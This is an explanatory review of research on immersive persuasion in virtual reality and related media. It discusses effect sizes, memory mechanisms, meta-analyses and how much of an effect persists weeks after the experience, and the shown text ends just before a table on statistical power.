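# How long do the effects of immersive persuasion last?

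## What is immersive persuasion, and what counts as a lasting change?

Immersive persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do by putting them through an experience, rather than giving them a message to read or hear as an ordinary campaign would. The experience often takes place in virtual reality (VR), a computer-generated environment that surrounds users, usually through a headset, and responds to their movements. It can also be a video game, an on-screen simulation or an encounter with an animated character. Psychologists began to work seriously with VR in the early 1990s, and Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025), in *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, put the number of headsets in use at more than 25 million. Therapists use VR to treat phobias, and employers use it to train staff. A smaller line of research has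 used it to try to make people waste less, think better of refugees or give more thought to their own future.

In an experiment on paper use, reported in *Short- and long-term effects of embodied experiences in immersive virtual environments*, Ahn, Bailenson and Park (2014) had some participants cut down a tree in a virtual forest and others read a description of tree-cutting. According to the review *Digital technologies for behavioral change in sustainability domains*, participants in the virtual forest heard its sounds through earphones and felt resistance from a joystick. Afterwards, an experimenter knocked over a cup of water, as if by accident, and asked for help cleaning it up. Participants who had cut down the virtual tree used 20 percent fewer napkins than those who had read about it.

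Participants had not been told that the napkins mattered, so the result is hard to attribute to politeness. But it comes from the same laboratory visit, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect remains a month later. In a second experiment by Ahn and colleagues, people questioned one week after the virtual tree-cutting reported more environmentally friendly behavior than those who had read about it or watched a video. This still doesn't show whether the effect lasts a month, and self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of napkins.

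### What makes an experience immersive

Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change someone's attitudes or behavior while leaving them free to refuse. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), a paper on animal-like virtual characters, similarly defines persuasive technology as interactive systems that aim to change attitudes, intentions or behaviors without coercion.

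Immersion is the degree to which the equipment surrounds the senses and responds to the body. A wide field of view increases it, as do images that shift correctly when the head turns. Presence is the user's feeling of being in the depicted place. *A Separate Reality* (2022), a review from the Event Lab at the University of Barcelona, compares immersion to the wavelength of light and presence to the color a viewer sees, which may differ between viewers. It also divides presence into the illusion of being in the place and the illusion that the events there are really happening. Most people jump back when a virtual cube drops toward their feet, although they know it isn't there. The second illusion breaks in ways that are hard to predict. Some participants in one scenario objected that soccer fans would never drink in a bar with that sort of decoration. In another scenario, people saw a whale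 swimming between tall buildings and made no comment.

Better equipment tends to strengthen presence but doesn't guarantee it, and people can feel present in a film or a book, as the scoping review *Immersive Virtual Reality for Health Promotion and Primary Prevention in Psychology* points out. Presence is also hard to measure, because answering questions about it can create the feeling. VR researcher Mel Slater once asked people how "colorful" their previous day had been, a concept he had made up. Their answers correlated with other items on the questionnaire, just as presence scores do.

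Interactivity is the capacity of a medium to respond to the user's input in real time. Ahn, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *Framing Virtual Experiences*, varied interactivity on its own. They put the virtual forest on a desktop monitor, where one scene showed a tree being cut down with a chainsaw and the other showed a tree being grown from a seedling by pumping water to it. Everyone in a given scene saw and heard the same things, but half worked a device that moved and vibrated like the saw or the pump, while the other half watched and could only turn the view with a mouse. It is unclear whether the extra interactivity helped. Ahn and colleagues write that it raised people's intentions to act and their later reports of having acted, but the averages they print are higher for the passive watchers on both measures.

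So a medium can have one of the two properties without the other. A desktop game responds to every keystroke, but it fills a small part of the player's view and does not track the player's body movements. A 360-degree video in a headset surrounds the viewer, but the story plays out the same way whatever the viewer does.

Embodiment means seeing a virtual body from a first-person view and having it move as one moves, so that it feels like one's own. *From Robot to Virtual Doppelganger* follows an account that divides this feeling into three parts: being located in the body, owning it and controlling it. A headset scene can also show the user no body at all, so *We Wait*, a study built around a VR news scene, treats the viewer's virtual body and the responsiveness of the other characters as separate factors. Perspective-taking in VR, which means simulating another person's situation from that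 person's point of view, usually relies on embodiment.

### Attitude, intention and behavior

An experience can change a person's feelings without changing anything else. *We Wait* describes two experiments by Banakou and Slater in which participants stayed silent while their virtual bodies spoke. Participants in both experiments felt some control over the virtual body, but only those whose virtual body had moved in sync with their own spoke differently afterwards.

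Something similar happens with attitudes, meaning how favorably a person judges something. *Can Virtual Reality Change Minds?* (2026) describes focus groups on refugee news in which people who watched the footage as a flat video felt distress but kept their opinions, while several headset viewers said theirs had become more positive. However, the moderators asked directly whether opinions had changed, which encourages people to say yes.

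Intentions are what people mean to do, which can differ greatly from what they do. In the desktop forest study, people who grew a tree had stronger intentions to recycle and buy recycled paper than people who cut one down (2.91 versus 2.63 on a five-point scale). But when water spilled, the growers used an average of 9.53 napkins and the cutters 10.00, a difference well within chance. Such gaps arise because people need an occasion to act on an intention, and they must remember it then and still find it worth the trouble.

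Behavior inside the headset also has to be considered separately, because the scene prompts the behavior and removes its usual drawbacks. One program described in *A Separate Reality* learned by trial and error that people step back when a virtual character comes too close, and used this to steer them to a chosen spot. It controlled where they stood without persuading them of anything. Only measurements taken outside the headset can show that a change has carried over. *Neurosustainability*, a review of research on sustainable choices, cites a study in which pop-ups about the impact of products led people to choose greener food in VR and in real shopping up to two weeks later.

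### How large is the change?

Napkins and five-point scales have no common unit, so researchers convert results to a standardized effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. In the desktop study, people who had no virtual experience used 13.00 napkins with a standard deviation of 5.44, and people who cut down the tree used 10.00 with a standard deviation of 3.29. Pooling the two deviations, with weight for the size of each group, gives 4.06, so

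d = (13.00 − 10.00) / 4.06 ≈ 0.74.

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hedges' g adjusts d, which slightly overestimates the effect in small samples. For the napkins, g is 0.73.

Any such estimate has a margin of error. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated studies. With n people in each of two groups, it extends roughly 1.96 × √(2/n) on either side of d. The napkin groups were small (21 and 47 people at the start), so the interval is wide, running from about 0.2, a small effect, to 1.3, a very large one.

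Some papers report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is d = 2r / √(1 − r²). Confusing the two measures can double or halve the apparent size of an effect. For example, Bailenson and colleagues give averages of 0.22 to 0.26 for the Proteus effect, but do not name the measure. The Proteus effect is people's tendency to act in line with the look of the avatar they use. These averages would be small as values of d, but as values of r they correspond to a d of 0.45 to 0.54.

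### How much is left?

A follow-up is a measurement taken some time after the experience has ended. The persistence ratio is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect measured immediately afterward. For example, if a hypothetical experience opens a gap of 0.50 standard deviations between the people who had it and a control group, and the gap is 0.20 four weeks later, the persistence ratio is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40 percent.

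How the effect changes after day 28 depends on the shape of the decline. If the decay is exponential, the effect loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time and is 0.50 × e^(−kt) after t days. For the effect to be 0.20 on day 28, k must be ln(2.5) / 28, or about 0.033 per day, which means a half-life of about 21 days. But the effect may instead have dropped early and then leveled off.

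| | Right after | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Early drop, then level | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Two measurements fit both rows equally well, so only a precise third measurement can tell them apart. With 100 people in each group, the interval around a gap of 0.20 extends 0.28 to either side, so it includes 0.08. Excluding 0.08 takes more than 500 people per group, which is one reason why statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists, matters even more at follow-up than on the day. The ratio of the second gap to the first is even less certain. With 50 people per group, the interval for the first gap in the example runs from 0.10 to 0.90 and the interval for the second from −0.19 to 0.59, so the ratio of 40 percent is much less precise than it sounds.

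Dropout, the loss of participants between measurements, can also distort the result. Suppose half of a group returns after four weeks, and they are the people for whom the effect lasted. If the effect is 0.20 among them and zero among the absent, the measured average will be 0.20 when the true average is 0.10. The distortion is worst when one group loses more people than the other, because the remaining groups are no longer a random split. This was a small problem in the desktop study, whose one-week analysis covered 90 of the 93 people who had used the virtual forest.

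A persistence ratio requires the same measure at both times, but Ahn and colleagues compared intentions on the day of the experiment with self-reported behavior a week later. They found a significant drop. The effect may have faded, or people may do less than they intend.

They did ask about one belief the same way throughout, that individual actions can improve the environment. The gap between the tree growers and the tree cutters was d = 0.58 right after the experience and 0.76 a week later, a persistence ratio of about 130 percent. The gap widened because the cutters' average fell from 3.16 to 2.94 on the five-point scale. The growers' average barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.59, so the ratio doesn't show that the benefit of growing a tree increased with time. Participants had averaged 3.42 before the experiment, and cutting down a virtual tree seems to have left people feeling more helpless.

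### Better than what?

Every effect size depends on a comparison, and studies of immersive persuasion often conflate three questions. These are whether the experience works better than doing nothing, whether it works better than the same content on a screen or page, and whether either advantage lasts.

The desktop study's napkin count addressed only the first of these. People who had used the virtual forest took about 25 percent fewer napkins than people who had not. But they had also heard a talk on how paper use leads to deforestation, and the control group, as far as the procedure shows, had not. The talk alone might account for some or all of the saving. To find out what the medium adds, a study needs a matched comparison, meaning a control group that gets the same content in a less immersive form. The 2014 experiment came closer because it used a printed description of the tree-cutting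 as a comparison, but it counted napkins only on the day of the experiment.

The answers can differ over time. For example, a headset scene might produce an effect of 0.50 compared with no treatment, and a video of the same scene 0.40, with both effects falling to 0.20 a month later. The content would then have had a lasting effect, but the additional 0.10 from the headset would be gone.

Real results are rarely this clear. *Virtual reality is only mildly effective in improving forest conservation behaviors* (2024) reports no additional impact of VR over a two-dimensional version, but the VR participants were more likely to engage with conservation content online three months later. Because this difference appeared late and on only one of several outcomes, it may be a delayed effect of the headset or chance, and the study would need to be repeated to find out. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented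 Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, a trial that connected people with their future selves, VR and a phone app did about equally well and both beat the control group, but part of the gain faded over six months.

Few trials provide evidence on all three questions. Bailenson and colleagues write that the vast majority of VR studies look at a single point in time. In studies that follow people for longer, the passage of time often accounts for as much of the variation in outcomes as the experimental treatment does.

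## Why might an experience change people for longer than a message?

A virtual scene ends when the headset comes off, so anyone who expects its effects to last for weeks has to explain what people retain from it. After reading a written appeal, people have a claim and some reasons that they can go over again later.

Researchers disagree about why. In *How good is "VR for Good"?*, a doctoral thesis on VR made for social causes, Nikolaou (2022) notes that some credit the richness of the medium, some the feeling of having acted in person, and some the view through another person's eyes. Nikolaou complains that scholars "reinvent the wheel" with each experiment. The explanation matters because each one implies a different rate of decay; for example, a racing pulse settles within the hour, but a skill can last for years.

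### Presence and emotional arousal

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that presence makes a scene stir people as a real event would. *The reality of virtual reality* (Schöne, Kisker and colleagues, 2023) tested this by raising 25 people 33 meters in a fire truck's basket, showing 24 others a 3D recording of the ride in a headset, and showing another 25 the same recording on a large screen. Both indoor groups stood in a replica of the basket with an unsteady floor and simulated wind, so only the display differed between them. Heart rate variability, which falls under stress, and brain rhythms linked to alertness and anxiety were similar in the real and virtual groups, and both groups differed from the screen group. With groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of half a standard deviation between the real and virtual rides, but the contrast with the screen is hard to dismiss.

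These readings were taken during the ride. If presence worked only through arousal, its effect should be largest in the first hour and nearly gone the next day. For the effect to last, the arousal has to produce something durable. The usual explanation is memory, because people tend to remember emotional events better than neutral ones.

*"Being there" and remembering it* supports this link with data from 244 people who had just seen an Avengers film. Viewers who felt more present remembered more details of the film, though they were no better at putting its scenes in order. Presence also accounted statistically for the link between emotion and memory for details. But the study did not vary how present viewers felt, so more attentive viewers may have both felt more present and remembered more.

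An experiment by Wessels and three co-authors (2026) suggests that VR does little to make ordinary scenes more memorable by making them more emotional. Sixty students watched some scenes in a headset and others as flat video. The odds that a student would call a scene emotional were 1.24 times as high in VR. A day later, the odds of recognizing a scene were 1.26 times as high if the student had found it positive rather than neutral. Suppose that people find 60 percent of flat scenes emotional and recognize 64 percent of neutral ones. VR would then raise the share of scenes found emotional by about 5 percentage points, and each of those additional scenes would be about 5 percentage points more likely to be recognized. Overall recognition would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, though arousal may do more when a scene is truly frightening.

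### Is a virtual scene stored like a lived event?

A stronger claim is that people remember a film as something they watched and a VR scene as something that happened to them. A VR scene would then be part of autobiographical memory, the memory of events in one's own life, which is linked to what people believe about themselves. The scene could keep influencing their choices for as long as they remember it, as a real trip might.

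The claim goes back to *Experiences in Virtual Reality*, in which Schöne, Wessels and Gruber showed people a motorcycle ride as either a 360-degree VR video or an ordinary video, then gave them a surprise recognition test 48 hours later. The VR group recognized more and took longer to answer. Schöne and colleagues took the slower answers as a sign that people were searching a large network of personal memories. But people who take longer to answer also tend to be right more often, so the extra time might explain part of the better score.

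Wessels and colleagues planned their experiment around an expected VR advantage of d = 0.71, taken from this earlier work. Each student watched 48 half-minute scenes, half in a headset and half projected on a wall. The next day, in a surprise memory test, they sorted 96 still images into old and new. Half took the test on a laptop and half in a headset. The researchers scored recognition with d′, which measures how well someone tells old images from new ones. A d′ of zero means guessing, and the measure is unrelated to the effect size d. The average was 1.32 for VR scenes and 1.35 for flat ones, so the expected VR advantage did not appear.

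| How students first saw the scene | d′, tested on a laptop | d′, tested in a headset |
|---|---|---|
| Flat video | 2.06 | 0.64 |
| VR | 1.67 | 0.97 |

Wessels and co-authors compare how each type of scene did on the two tests. Flat scenes did much worse when the test moved from the laptop to the headset, while VR scenes did better on the laptop than in the headset, which suggests that VR memories depend less on the setting. Comparing the two types of scene within each test allows a simpler explanation. Flat scenes led by 0.39 on the laptop and VR scenes led by 0.33 in the headset, so the headset test may just have been harder, with a similar bonus on each side for matching the original medium. The laptop results matter more for persuasion because people make nearly all their decisions outside a headset, and VR scenes had no lead on the laptop test.

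The evidence from brain recordings has also weakened. Kisker, Gruber and Schöne (2020), in *Virtual reality experiences promote autobiographical retrieval mechanisms*, showed 39 people short videos in VR or on a screen and tested them an hour later. Only the screen group showed the usual difference between the brain's responses to old and new pictures, which might mean that VR memories take less effort to retrieve. Kisker, Soethe and colleagues (2025), in *Engrams Formed in Virtual Reality Exhibit Reduced Familiarity Upon Retrieval*, had 31 people view 100 everyday objects in a headset and 100 on a monitor. They expected better memory for the VR objects but found no difference, although there were hints in the recordings that people relied less on a vague sense of familiarity when recognizing the VR objects. A follow-up with another 31 people, by Kisker, Sagehorn and Gruber (2026), in *Electrophysiological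 correlates of contextual retrieval following virtual reality and desktop-based encoding*, again found equal recognition, and direct comparisons of the brain responses did not establish a difference between the two media.

A defender of the claim could fairly object that seeing an object on a gray table for 1.5 seconds is hardly an event, while a motorcycle ride is. But the much richer scenes Wessels used showed no advantage either. *New is not always better* (Johnsdorf, Pham and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes that VR does not necessarily improve memory.

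Another test is whether people later mistake virtual events for real ones. Rubo, Messerli and Munsch (2021), in *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, showed 19 people animal figurines for five seconds each, as physical models, in VR or on a monitor. Each block mixed two of the three formats, and participants afterwards said where they had seen each animal. They were wrong 16.6 percent of the time when choosing between VR and reality, 10.8 percent between the monitor and reality, and 25.6 percent between VR and the monitor. So people do seem to remember virtual figurines more like real ones than they remember figurines on a monitor, but they still confused VR with the monitor more often than with reality. Among high-confidence answers, errors were most common for figurines seen in VR.

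*Was it real or virtual* (2024) confirms the confusion with newer headsets in a study of 29 people. Participants used clues such as poor rendering to tell virtual memories from real ones, so mistakes may become more common as graphics improve. If people forget where they saw something sooner than they forget what they saw, they should also make more mistakes as time passes, and a virtual event's influence might last or even grow. Rubo and colleagues tested people right after each block and had told them to remember the source, so their experiment can't settle whether this happens. It also didn't concern attitudes, and none of these memory experiments showed that a confused memory changes what a person thinks a month later.

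### Learning about oneself from a borrowed body

Self-perception theory holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing themselves, much as an outsider would. Someone who has spent ten minutes in a tall, confident-looking virtual body might conclude that they are a confident person. That belief should last until something contradicts it, and seeing their own body again may do so as soon as the headset comes off.

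The first experiments on the Proteus effect, by Yee and Bailenson in 2007, are consistent with this account but don't prove it. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024), participants looked at their avatar in a virtual mirror for about a minute and then met another person in the virtual room. Those with attractive avatars stood closer to that person and revealed more about themselves. In a second experiment, participants with taller avatars proposed splitting a sum of money more in their own favor. The other person always saw an avatar with neutral looks or of equal height, so the participants were not responding to different treatment.

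But priming would produce the same results. The sight of a tall body would bring ideas of power to mind without leading people to any conclusion about themselves, and the effect should wear off soon. Martin Coesel and colleagues dispute that self-perception is the cause and point out that very few studies have tried to find out what is. The speaking experiments by Banakou and Slater come closer to testing body ownership, because they varied whether the virtual body moved in sync with the participant, but they measured speech only in the same session. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Body Ownership Illusions* (2023), which covers 111 papers, reports that people generally feel only modest ownership of a virtual body and that the research lacks statistical power.

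A virtual body might also help indirectly, by strengthening memory. According to *Subjective feeling of re‐experiencing past events using immersive virtual reality*, seeing one's own body in the scene seemed to keep people from forgetting events that were unimportant at the time.

### Practice and the belief that one can act

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out an action. An experience can raise it by letting people do the thing and see it work, which a leaflet can't. This effect should fade more slowly than those of the other mechanisms, because each success in real life renews the belief. The best evidence for it is VR exposure therapy, which has changed patients' behavior over the long term. Schöne and colleagues caution, however, that these patients tend to react extremely to the things they fear, so the results may not apply to other people.

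Among persuasion studies, the desktop forest study has the most direct evidence measured after a delay. The tree growers' belief that individual actions can improve the environment held up for a week, but they had used about as many napkins as the tree cutters, probably because pumping water to a seedling doesn't give people practice at using fewer napkins. The belief is also slightly different from self-efficacy, since a person can think that recycling helps and still doubt that they will keep it up.

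Feeling in control may also affect memory. *Sense of Agency during Encoding Predicts Subjective Reliving* links the sense of being in control during a virtual scene to how vividly people relive it later. But Rubo and colleagues let some participants handle the figurines and found no evidence that doing so changed how well they remembered the source.

### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call absorption in a story transportation. A transported reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and has little attention left for objections, and so accepts beliefs from the story without much argument. Such a belief might last a long time because the reader has no rebuttal to it, and some printed stories have influenced readers more after two weeks than on the day they read them. But the belief might also give way at the first good objection, because the reader never prepared an answer.

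*Historical Time Machines Revisited* applies this theory to VR. In the study, 106 people spent ten minutes in a virtual version of the Amsterdam annex where Anne Frank hid from the Nazis, and listened to passages from her diary. They then rated how absorbed they had been and how far they agreed with statements such as that everyone in a society should be able to feel safe. Agreement averaged 23.7 out of 25, so hardly anyone could have agreed much more. The participants had not rated the statements beforehand, and there was no group without the headset. The study therefore can't show that the story changed anyone's mind, even if absorption and belief were correlated. It also did not measure beliefs again later.

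People's existing values could also explain any such correlation. People interpret what they see in ways that suit those values, which also affect how absorbed they become. A visitor who already cares about refugees may be more moved by the annex and leave with the opinions they came with.

### Making remote consequences feel close

People tend to think abstractly about events that are far off in time or space, and to give them less weight. Psychologists call this psychological distance. A VR scene might reduce it by putting the user on a melting glacier, leaving them with a concrete image that comes to mind when they think about climate change. The effect should fade as the image fades, unless news or weather brings it back.

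*Increasing awareness of climate change*, by Thoma, Hartmann and colleagues, compared VR environments on climate change with control conditions and found no significant difference on any of four measures. Environmental awareness rose significantly within the VR groups but not within the control groups, which Thoma and colleagues take as a sign that VR is likelier to change attitudes. That doesn't follow, because the direct comparison found no significant difference. One rise can be significant and another just miss the threshold when the two are nearly the same size. Abstract virtual environments worked as well as more elaborate ones, which is some evidence against the idea that the effect comes from a lifelike picture.

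*Effects of VR on Emotions and Behavioral Intentions*, by Weller and colleagues, cites older research in which people who had seen environmental destruction firsthand acted more in line with their attitudes. The paper's own experiment, on virtual destruction, measured intentions to act but not behavior. The future-self trial, which tried to make the future feel closer, followed participants for longer, but its gains partly faded and did not depend on the headset.

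### What works against a lasting effect

A headset can also reduce what people learn. According to cognitive load theory, working memory is limited, so a person taking in sights, sounds and feelings has less capacity for the content. Someone who has turned to look behind them may also miss what the narrator says. *Historical Time Machines Revisited* cites an experiment by Parong and Mayer in which a VR history lesson stirred emotions that distracted people from the information, and they learned less. It also cites a 2022 study by Ahn and colleagues that found poorer recall of content in VR. People may not notice the loss, because they can feel well informed without knowing the facts.

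Cognitive load could increase persuasion at first but reduce it later. People who are too occupied to argue back may agree at once, but they also take away fewer reasons to rehearse once the feeling has faded. If so, immersive persuasion would have a large immediate effect and a low persistence ratio.

Novelty may inflate the early results in a similar way. In the 2025 experiment by Kisker and colleagues, 25 of the 31 participants had tried a headset before, but only one was a regular user. A first or second visit to VR is memorable because it is new, and that advantage should shrink as headsets become common.

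An experience's effects can also weaken when people return to their everyday surroundings. *Changing between virtual reality and real-world adversely affects memory recall accuracy* reports that people recalled less when they switched between VR and the real world after learning, but not when they stayed in VR throughout. But in *Context-dependent memory recall in HMD-based immersive virtual environments*, 92 students learned lists of words in a virtual room and recalled them equally well there and in a virtual outdoor scene. Habits are probably a bigger obstacle than forgetting. Someone who decides in a virtual forest to waste less paper may remember the forest perfectly and still reach for the paper towels next to the sink at home.

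## How large are the effects right after the experience, and how far can they be trusted?

To work out how much of an effect is left after a month, we need to know how large it was on the day. The persistence ratio divides the later effect by the immediate one, so if the immediate effect is overestimated, a lasting change will seem to have faded. Several teams have published meta-analyses of the immediate effect, which convert each study's result to a standardized effect size and average them, giving more weight to the more precise results.

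### What the pooled studies show

*Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) combined 85 studies with 11,746 participants. Of these, 66 came from six earlier meta-analyses, after removing duplicates and studies that did not fit, and 19 were newer. The studies used headsets to show people the lives of others who face exclusion or hardship, such as refugees or patients with schizophrenia, and measured empathy, attitudes, intentions or behavior toward them. The average effect was g = 0.44 in the studies from the earlier meta-analyses and 0.36 in the newer ones. In a two-group comparison, 0.44 means that the average person in the VR group scores higher than about 67 percent of the other group.

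Four of the earlier meta-analyses also give an overall average. *Virtual reality improves emotional but not cognitive empathy* (Martingano, Herrera and Konrath, 2021) covered 43 publications with 5,644 participants. *Measurement of empathy in virtual reality with head-mounted displays* (Lee, Shin and Gil, 2024) reviewed headset studies of empathy, and *Understanding how immersive media enhance prosociality* (Canet and Sánchez-Castillo, 2024) included every kind of concern for others. *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality* (Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe, 2022) examined 50 findings on social attitudes from 39 studies. Canet and Marin-Garcia count 24 results from 16 publications in that paper's average.

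| Meta-analysis | Results pooled | Average effect | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martingano and colleagues | 51 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 87% |
| Lee and colleagues | 49 | 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.59 | 76% |
| Canet and Sánchez-Castillo | 43 | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 77% |
| Boomgaarden and colleagues | 24 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.34 | 45% |

The last column shows heterogeneity as I², the share of the variation between results beyond what sampling chance would produce. For the 66 studies that averaged 0.44, I² was 83 percent, so most of the variation reflects real differences in content, participants or method. If a typical study has 138 people in two equal groups, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of the true effects of individual experiences at about 0.37, with most effects between −0.3 and 1.2. The narrow intervals in the table describe the average across experiences, and a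 new VR scene could still do nothing or backfire.

The agreement among the averages is also weaker support than it looks, because several rows in the table rely partly on the same articles. The six earlier meta-analyses included 147 journal articles in total, counting repeats, but only 110 different ones.

The subject of the experience accounts for some of the spread in effects. Studies about refugees averaged 0.56. Nine studies about groups whom people often blame for their situation, such as drug users, binge drinkers and homeless people, averaged 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero.

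The size of the effect may also depend on the type of outcome. The average effect was 0.47 for intentions, 0.38 for attitudes and 0.14 for actual behavior, such as donating or signing a petition. Only nine studies measured behavior, and the p-value that Canet and Marin-Garcia report implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.02 to 0.26 for it. They found no statistically significant difference between the types of outcome, so the gap between intentions and behavior could be due to chance. But the desktop forest study found a similar pattern, in which intentions changed and napkin use hardly did.

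Meta-analysts have argued most about which kind of empathy VR affects. Emotional empathy is sharing or responding to another person's feelings, and cognitive empathy is working out what the person thinks and feels. Martingano and colleagues found an effect on emotional empathy only. Lee and colleagues found an effect on cognitive empathy only, as did an earlier meta-analysis by Ventura and colleagues, which included just three studies of cognitive empathy. Canet and Marin-Garcia think Lee and colleagues mistakenly counted a scale for health workers as a measure of cognitive empathy when it covers both kinds.

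Their own averages are 0.45 for emotional empathy and 0.20 for cognitive empathy, and only the first is statistically significant. They lean toward Martingano's view and explain the gap by saying that understanding another person takes longer than a single session. But they make the same mistake Thoma and colleagues made with climate attitudes, treating one significant result and one non-significant result as evidence of a difference. The p-values imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.48 for cognitive empathy, which includes the emotional average, and the direct comparison found no significant difference. The data don't yet show that VR increases emotional empathy more than cognitive empathy.

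### How much of the effect belongs to the headset?

The averages around 0.4 mix several kinds of comparison. Of the 85 studies in the 2025 collection, 41 compared a headset with a less immersive version, such as a screen or a text. Eight compared VR perspective-taking with imagining or reading about the other person's situation, and 20 compared two kinds of VR experience, for example embodying a Black avatar or a white one. Fifteen measured people before and after the experience, and most of those had no second group. Only a few studies included a group that got no persuasive content.

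So the collection gives no clean estimate of the effect of VR compared with no treatment. The before-and-after studies come closest, but some of the change they record could come from people answering the same questions twice. When a study reported before-and-after scores, Canet and Marin-Garcia often used those instead of the difference between its groups, so the 0.44 includes more of this weaker evidence.

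Matched comparisons give a better idea of what immersion adds. Boomgaarden and colleagues pooled only studies that compared levels of immersion, which probably explains why their average effect is the lowest in the table. They still found that VR changed social attitudes significantly more than non-immersive versions did. An effect of 0.21 means that the average person in the VR group scored higher than about 58 percent of those who got the less immersive version.

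Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, asked the same question about stories told in 360-degree video, using 22 publications with 2,608 participants. The results favored the more immersive versions, but immersion did not significantly increase transportation (absorption in the story). Ma and colleagues suggest that a surrounding scene may draw attention away from the plot.

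Canet and Marin-Garcia also grouped the matched comparisons by what the headset was compared with, and pooled each group. The intervals below are approximations calculated from their p-values.

| Headset compared with | Results pooled | Average advantage | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video on a screen | 31 | 0.53 | 0.14 to 0.92 | 96% |
| 360-degree video on a screen | 14 | 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.60 | 87% |
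| Text | 10 | 0.45 | −0.67 to 1.57 | 98% |
| Text, without three outliers | 7 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 35% |

They read the first row as confirming the advantage of immersive media over screens. Its interval is very wide, and it should be wider still because the 31 results come from about 20 studies and the analysis treats several outcomes from the same people as separate evidence. In the second row, the screen viewers could also look around the scene, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the headset. The advantage is smaller in that row and could be zero, but the two rows overlap too much to prove that being able to look around explains the difference.

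The rows for text show how much a few results can change such averages. One experiment on school bullying, by Liu and colleagues, found g = −3.26 in favor of the text, a very large effect for psychology. The VR version never showed the victim, who was shut in a bathroom stall, while readers may have pictured the victim. Removing that result raises the average advantage of VR over text from 0.45 to 0.85. Removing two further outliers, which favored VR, lowers it to 0.30.

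Cheap equipment did worse. The effect of phones in cardboard viewers was only 0.15 larger than that of less immersive versions, and the difference was not significant. Ma and colleagues had recommended these viewers for reaching large audiences because they are cheap.

Seeing through another person's eyes did not clearly help either. Boomgaarden and colleagues found that embodiment did not change the size of the effect. In the 2025 collection, 360-degree films in which the viewer is only a witness had an average effect of 0.53, and computer-generated scenes in the first person had an average effect of 0.40, but the difference was not significant. A small number of experiments that put white participants in Black avatars did produce larger changes on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly people link a group with good or bad words.

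A cautious estimate from the matched comparisons is that the headset has an advantage of 0.2 to 0.3 on the day of the experience, mostly on questionnaires. That is worth having for a campaign that already owns the headsets, but it is small enough that modest bias could account for much of it.

### Counting the studies that worked

None of these averages describes what happens later. Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken immediately after the experience. They excluded data that Phillips and colleagues collected over three weeks and data that Branham collected after five days.

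Hirzle, Jiang and Hornbæk (2026) cover later measurements in their scoping review, *Experiencing Change*. A scoping review maps what researchers have tried in a field and does not calculate an average effect. They searched four databases for papers that mention "behavior change" together with VR or augmented reality, which overlays digital objects on the user's real surroundings. From 1,454 records they kept 53 papers, published between 2002 and 2025, most of them on health or the environment. Only 27 of the 53 measured real behavior outside the headset. The rest measured intentions, behavior inside the simulation, or related outcomes such as attitudes.

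| Question | Papers that tested it | Positive | Mixed | No positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people change right after? | 36 | 25 | 4 | 7 |
| Was there a change two weeks to three months later? | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Did the immersive version beat another kind? | 19 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

Hirzle and colleagues are optimistic about these results. About 70 percent of the papers that tested short-term effects found a positive one, as did 67 percent of those that tested long-term effects, and 47 percent of the comparisons favored the immersive version. The similarity of the first two percentages can't show that the effects of immersive experiences barely fade over time.

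A paper counted as positive if its main measure showed a statistically significant improvement, whatever the size of the effect. An intervention that lost three quarters of its effect in a month would still count as a long-term success if the remaining quarter was significant. The result also depends on the number of participants, since a large study can detect a small benefit that a small study would miss.

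The nine papers with follow-ups are not a random sample of the 53. Researchers may be more likely to run a follow-up when they expect the change to last. Even if the nine papers were a random sample, six successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 88 percent.

At least one of the nine is also a treatment for a phobia. Jurcik and colleagues used augmented reality to show a realistic spider to people who fear spiders, and the patients' behavior had improved further a month after treatment. People in treatment want to change and practice doing so, which may not be true of a campaign's audience. By contrast, Vankov and colleagues simulated drug-impaired driving in VR and found no effect on self-reported impaired driving over three months.

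The comparisons with other methods have a similar problem. In a 2002 trial by Wiederhold and colleagues on the fear of flying, 90 percent of the patients treated with VR could fly three months later, compared with 10 percent of those who had only imagined flights. But the trial didn't include a video of the same flight, so it doesn't show how well that would have worked. None of the three papers that compared intentions found a clear advantage for the immersive version.

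### What small groups can detect

Because Hirzle and colleagues counted significant results, the statistical power of the studies matters. With n people in each of two groups, a result is significant at the usual 5 percent level if the gap exceeds its margin of error, 1.96 × √(2/n). To clear that bar in 80 percent of studies, the true effect must lie another 0.84 × √(2/n) above it. Solving for n gives

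n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

For an effect of 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples that number. The table uses the formula in reverse, going from group size to effect size, then shows what happens when the true effect is 0.40, close to the averages in the meta-analyses.

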